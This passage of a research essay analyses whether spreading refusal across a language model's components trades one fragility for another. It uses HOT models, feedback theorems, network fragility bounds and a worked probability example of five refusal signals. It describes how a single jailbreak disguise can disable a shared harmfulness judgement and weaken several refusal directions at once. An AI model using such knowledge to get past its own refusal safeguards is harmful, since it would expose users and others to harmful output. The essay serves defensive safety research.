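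Tuning can also go too far when the hazards haven't changed. Stromberg and Carlson (2006) applied HOT to the ageing immune system in *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence*. Their simulated body had room for 33,000 immune cells. At first these were all naive cells, which had met no infection and were spread evenly over the possible types of germ. Each infection replaced some naive cells with memory cells suited to that germ. In one example, the second infection with a germ did about a sixth as much damage as the first.

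The researchers then exposed the body to 400 infections drawn from 36 kinds, a few common and many rare. The expected damage from the next infection fell until about the 250th and then rose, because few naive cells remained to fight germs that were new to the body. The variation in damage between kinds of infection grew throughout, so rare infections were becoming more dangerous even while the expected damage was falling.

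A developer who keeps training on known jailbreaks and watches only the average attack success rate could miss a similar change. But the simulation's result depends on two assumptions that are doubtful for a language model. The first is that the total number of cells is fixed, so every memory cell displaces a naive one. The second is that memory of one infection gives no help against another, because Stromberg and Carlson placed the 36 infections so far apart. In language models, protection against one attack often carries over to others. For example, silencing neurons during training also reduced the success of ten kinds of prompt attack that the training had not simulated.

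The objective also matters. Newman and colleagues made disastrous fires much rarer in their model by giving large losses extra weight in the objective. A developer could do something similar by training against the worst result over many kinds of attack instead of the average, although this would still omit attacks nobody had thought of.

### Does the feedback theorem apply?

Under Bode's theorem, a feedback loop that suppresses some disturbances must amplify others to balance them. A single pass through a transformer has no such loop, because the layers run in order and nothing returns to an earlier one. The loop gain *F* is therefore zero, so the sensitivity *S* = 1/(1 − *F*) is 1 at every frequency and its logarithm is 0, which leaves no suppression or amplification to balance. Heads that write to the same residual stream may compensate for one another, but they do so in parallel or in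 later layers, which is not feedback.

Writing a reply does involve a loop. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (2026) sets out the process formally. The model draws token *y*ₜ from the distribution

*p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁; *X*, *θ*)

where *X* is the request and *θ* the weights. Each token depends on all the tokens already written, so one bad token can affect the rest of the reply. Training a model to return to refusal after a harmful opening, as DeepRefusal does, makes use of this loop.

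There is a version of the theorem for loops that advance in steps. For such a loop, Emami-Naeini and de Roover derive

∫₀^2π ln|*S*| d*ω* = 2π Σ ln|*p*ᵢ|

where the *p*ᵢ are the growth factors per step of any parts that would run away if someone cut the loop. If there are none, the total is zero and the geometric mean of *S* over all frequencies is exactly 1. In their example of a magnetic levitation system, one part would grow by 22 per cent at each step without feedback. The geometric mean of *S* is then 1.22, however good the controller is. The frequencies also have an upper limit, because nothing can alternate faster than once per step, so a designer can't spread the amplification over an endless range.

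Like the original theorem, this version requires a stable, linear loop with unchanging rules. Nobody appears to have shown that text generation meets these conditions, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A language model's calculations are nonlinear, it usually picks each token at random from a fixed vocabulary, and its replies end after a varying number of tokens. Before applying the theorem, researchers would have to decide which number represents the loop's output and what it means for a disturbance to text to have a frequency.

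The theorem has broader versions based on information theory, so a language model's nonlinearity alone doesn't rule out applying it. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) gives one for a class of nonlinear systems. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes limits that hold for any stabilising controller that uses only past information, including one that learns. But these results concern a controller that holds a system steady against disturbances. The 2015 theorem also requires the starting state to have finite differential entropy (a measure of uncertainty for continuous quantities), which a prompt made of discrete tokens doesn't have.

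Even in engineering, the balance does not always hold. In *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer*, Muramatsu (2025) studied a controller that uses time delays to cancel disturbances that almost repeat. Its integral is negative, so it suppresses more than it amplifies. In the version that runs in discrete time steps, the integral is negative because the controller reacts within the current step. A language model probably couldn't avoid the balance this way, because its next token can depend only on earlier ones.

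The theorem could become more relevant if developers put explicit control loops around a model. Spreading refusal over heads or directions does not add such a loop, but the survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes recent work that treats models as dynamical systems, analyses their stability and connects them to external controllers that monitor the output and send corrections. If such a controller adjusted a measurable quantity, engineers could at least check the theorem's conditions.

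### A trade-off in linear networks

A nearer result concerns networks directly. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, proved that a linear network can't be both very responsive and very robust to changes in its connections. Their network follows

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*

where *x* lists the states of *n* nodes, *A* holds the strengths of the connections and *u* is an outside input that reaches *n*(c) of the nodes through *B*. The robustness *r* is the size of the smallest change to *A* that makes the network unstable, so that a small disturbance grows without limit. Fragility is 1/*r*. Responsiveness, *σ*, measures how strongly the nodes react, on average, to brief inputs. If the connections are symmetric, then

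*σ* ≤ (*n*(c)/*n*) × 1/(2*r*)

A single node shows why. Suppose its state fades according to d*x*/d*t* = −*ax* + *u*. After a brief push of size 1, the state is *e*^(−*at*), and the integral of its square over time is 1/(2*a*), which is the responsiveness. A change of *a* in the connection stops the state from fading, so *r* = *a*. A smaller *a* makes the state fade more slowly, which raises the responsiveness but lowers *r*. With *a* = 1, the responsiveness is 0.5 and the network stays stable under any change smaller than 1. With *a* = 0.1, the responsiveness is 5, but a change of just over 0.1 makes the network unstable.

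If the network grows while the number of nodes that receive input stays the same, *n*(c)/*n* shrinks and the network must become less responsive or more fragile. Pasqualetti and colleagues found this trade-off in simplified models of ecosystems, brain circuits and lines of cars. As an algorithm altered a model ecosystem of 40 species to increase the total population, the ecosystem became more responsive and more fragile.

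The inequality is only an upper limit. A badly designed network can be fragile and unresponsive at once, and improving it need not involve any trade-off. Asymmetry loosens the limit further. The general formula is

*σ* ≤ (*n*(c)/*n*) × (1 + 4‖*A* − *A*ᵀ‖/(3π*r*)) × 1/*r*

where ‖*A* − *A*ᵀ‖ measures how far the connections in one direction differ from those in the other. The trade-off is clear only if this quantity stays bounded. Pasqualetti and colleagues also limit their conclusions to linear networks and to the behaviour of nonlinear ones close to an equilibrium.

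A single pass through a transformer is an extreme case of asymmetry, because information moves only forward through the layers. Suppose two nodes each fade at a rate of 1, and the first connects to the second with strength 10. This network is fragile by Pasqualetti and colleagues' measure, because adding a return connection of just over 0.1 makes it unstable. But no change to the forward connection, however large, can make it unstable. Someone who edits a transformer's weights changes the strength of forward connections and can't add a return path. Instability is therefore the wrong kind of failure to look for in a single pass, and a model can stop refusing without becoming unstable.

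A looser version of the argument may still hold. A model that answers a question about killing weeds but refuses one about killing a neighbour must respond strongly to small differences in wording, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity. This is a reasonable worry about any model that refuses selectively, whether or not refusal is spread across its components, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

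### Five safeguards

Simple probability gives a more useful guide to what spreading can achieve. Imagine a model with five refusal signals, each of which misses 20 per cent of harmful requests. If they miss independently and any one of them can trigger refusal, a harmful request gets through only when all five miss it:

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032 per cent

Now suppose that on 5 per cent of harmful requests, one shared cause disables all five signals, and that they remain independent on the rest:

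0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁵ = 0.0503, or about 5 per cent

A common-cause failure that looks minor has made harmful answers more than 150 times as frequent.

Extra signals can also increase over-refusal. Suppose each of five signals wrongly fires on 2 per cent of harmless requests, independently of the others, and any one is enough to trigger a refusal. The model then refuses 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent, of harmless requests. Requiring several signals to fire before refusing reduces these mistakes but lets more harmful requests through.

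| Signals needed for refusal | Harmful requests missed, no common cause | Harmful requests missed, 5% common cause | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 20% | 24% | 2% |
| Any one of five | 0.032% | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| Any two of five | 0.67% | 5.6% | 0.38% |
| Any three of five | 5.8% | 10.5% | 0.008% |

In every column, requiring two of the five signals is better than relying on a single one. Spreading can therefore reduce both kinds of error if the signals are at least partly independent. A language model combines its signals in a way that has a similar effect, although it doesn't count votes.

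With the common cause present, adding signals soon helps little. If any one signal can trigger refusal, going from three signals to five reduces missed harmful requests from 5.8 to 5.0 per cent but raises over-refusal from 5.9 to 9.6 per cent. Halving the probability of the common cause would reduce misses with three signals to 3.3 per cent. An attacker can also exploit the shared weakness by trying repeatedly. If each new disguise for a request has an independent 5 per cent chance of disabling every signal, at least one of 20 disguises will do so 64 per cent of the time. If five signals failed independently, the chance of any success in 20 attempts would be less than 1 per cent.

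The most plausible common cause of failure in a language model is a shared judgement of harmfulness. If every refusal signal depends on the same earlier recognition that a request is harmful, a disguise that prevents this recognition disables them all. Coalson and Hong suspect something similar in Gemma-2-9B, which may follow scrambled requests without recognising that they are harmful. Gaps in the training data could also be a common cause, because all the signals in a fail-closed model are learned from the same 5,000 harmful requests. The signals also share the residual stream and may all act mainly at the start of a reply.

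Measurements from Coalson and Hong's fail-closed Llama-3-8B suggest how much margin such signals have. The model's activations had a cosine of 0.07 to 0.08 with each of the five active refusal directions on undisguised harmful requests, and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. Two kinds of jailbreak weakened the first two directions the most. They lowered the cosines for those directions to between 0.03 and 0.04, close to the harmless level, and left the other three at about 0.04 or higher. One prompt could therefore almost cancel two signals and remove much of the margin in the others.

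A shared judgement has the advantage that the model refuses fewer harmless requests. If all five signals make the same mistakes, it refuses 2 per cent of these requests, compared with 9.6 per cent if their mistakes are independent. Developers who make the signals more independent should therefore expect over-refusal to rise unless they also make each signal more accurate.

### An experiment that could settle the question

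Existing studies can't separate the effects of spreading refusal from those of extra refusal training or of tuning to particular attacks. Researchers could separate them by training four versions of the same model on the same harmful and harmless requests for the same number of steps. Two versions would use a method that spreads refusal, and two would not. Within each pair, one would be trained against a narrow set of disturbances and the other against a broad set. Researchers would need to train each version several times, since results can vary by chance, and check directly that refusal had spread where it was supposed to.

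The researchers would then score every version, along with the original model, on a grid of disturbances. The training would have simulated some of these, such as the removal of certain neurons or a known class of jailbreak. Others would be held out, such as compression, fine-tuning on harmless data, a less widely used language, a long conversation or a task that involves tool calls. The researchers should choose the held-out set before training. Carlson and Doyle warn that it is difficult to predict which details a HOT system will be sensitive to, so the set should be varied. It should also include disturbances that the versions without spreading withstand well, because researchers couldn't detect a new fragility where those versions already fail.

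All four versions should refuse the same share of harmless requests. Otherwise, a version could look robust just because it refuses more of everything. With this control, the results would be fairly easy to interpret.

| Spread versions compared with matched unspread ones | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Better on simulated disturbances, worse on held-out ones, after both narrow and broad training | Spreading itself trades one fragility for another |
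| Worse on held-out disturbances only after narrow training | The trade-off exists, but tuning is an essential part of the cause, as in HOT |
| Better on simulated disturbances, no worse on any held-out one | No trade-off within the range tested |
| No better on either | Spreading adds nothing to ordinary refusal training |

If narrow training made the unspread version just as fragile to held-out disturbances, that would be further evidence that tuning causes the fragility. The third result would refute the claim that spreading refusal must make a model weaker against these disturbances. No experiment could refute the vaguer claim that there is a new fragility somewhere, so anyone who expects a trade-off should say in advance where it will appear.

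The comparison would need more test requests than most studies use. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 10 to 15 per cent, researchers would need about 700 requests for each version. With 20 held-out disturbances, at least one would probably look worse by chance, so researchers would need to retest any apparent weakness on new requests.

Success rates alone might not show a change in how hard an attack is. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the computation that attacks require. An automated gradient-based search needed almost twenty times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5-billion-parameter version, while another attack, JailBroken, needed only 2.7 times as much. The study also found that safety training improved robustness more for some categories of harm than for others. A model with safety spread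 across its components might similarly require much more computation to attack in one way and hardly any more in another.

In the closest existing comparison, Coalson and Hong trained two versions of Gemma-2-2B on the same data, removing all known refusal directions together during training in one and only the newest in the other. The versions differed by no more than about 3 per cent in general accuracy and compliance with harmless requests. The version trained with joint removal was much more resistant to jailbreaks, which the training had not simulated, and this counts against a trade-off for those attacks. However, both versions were trained with directions removed, and the comparison didn't cover compression, further fine-tuning, other languages or tool use, where a new fragility could still appear.
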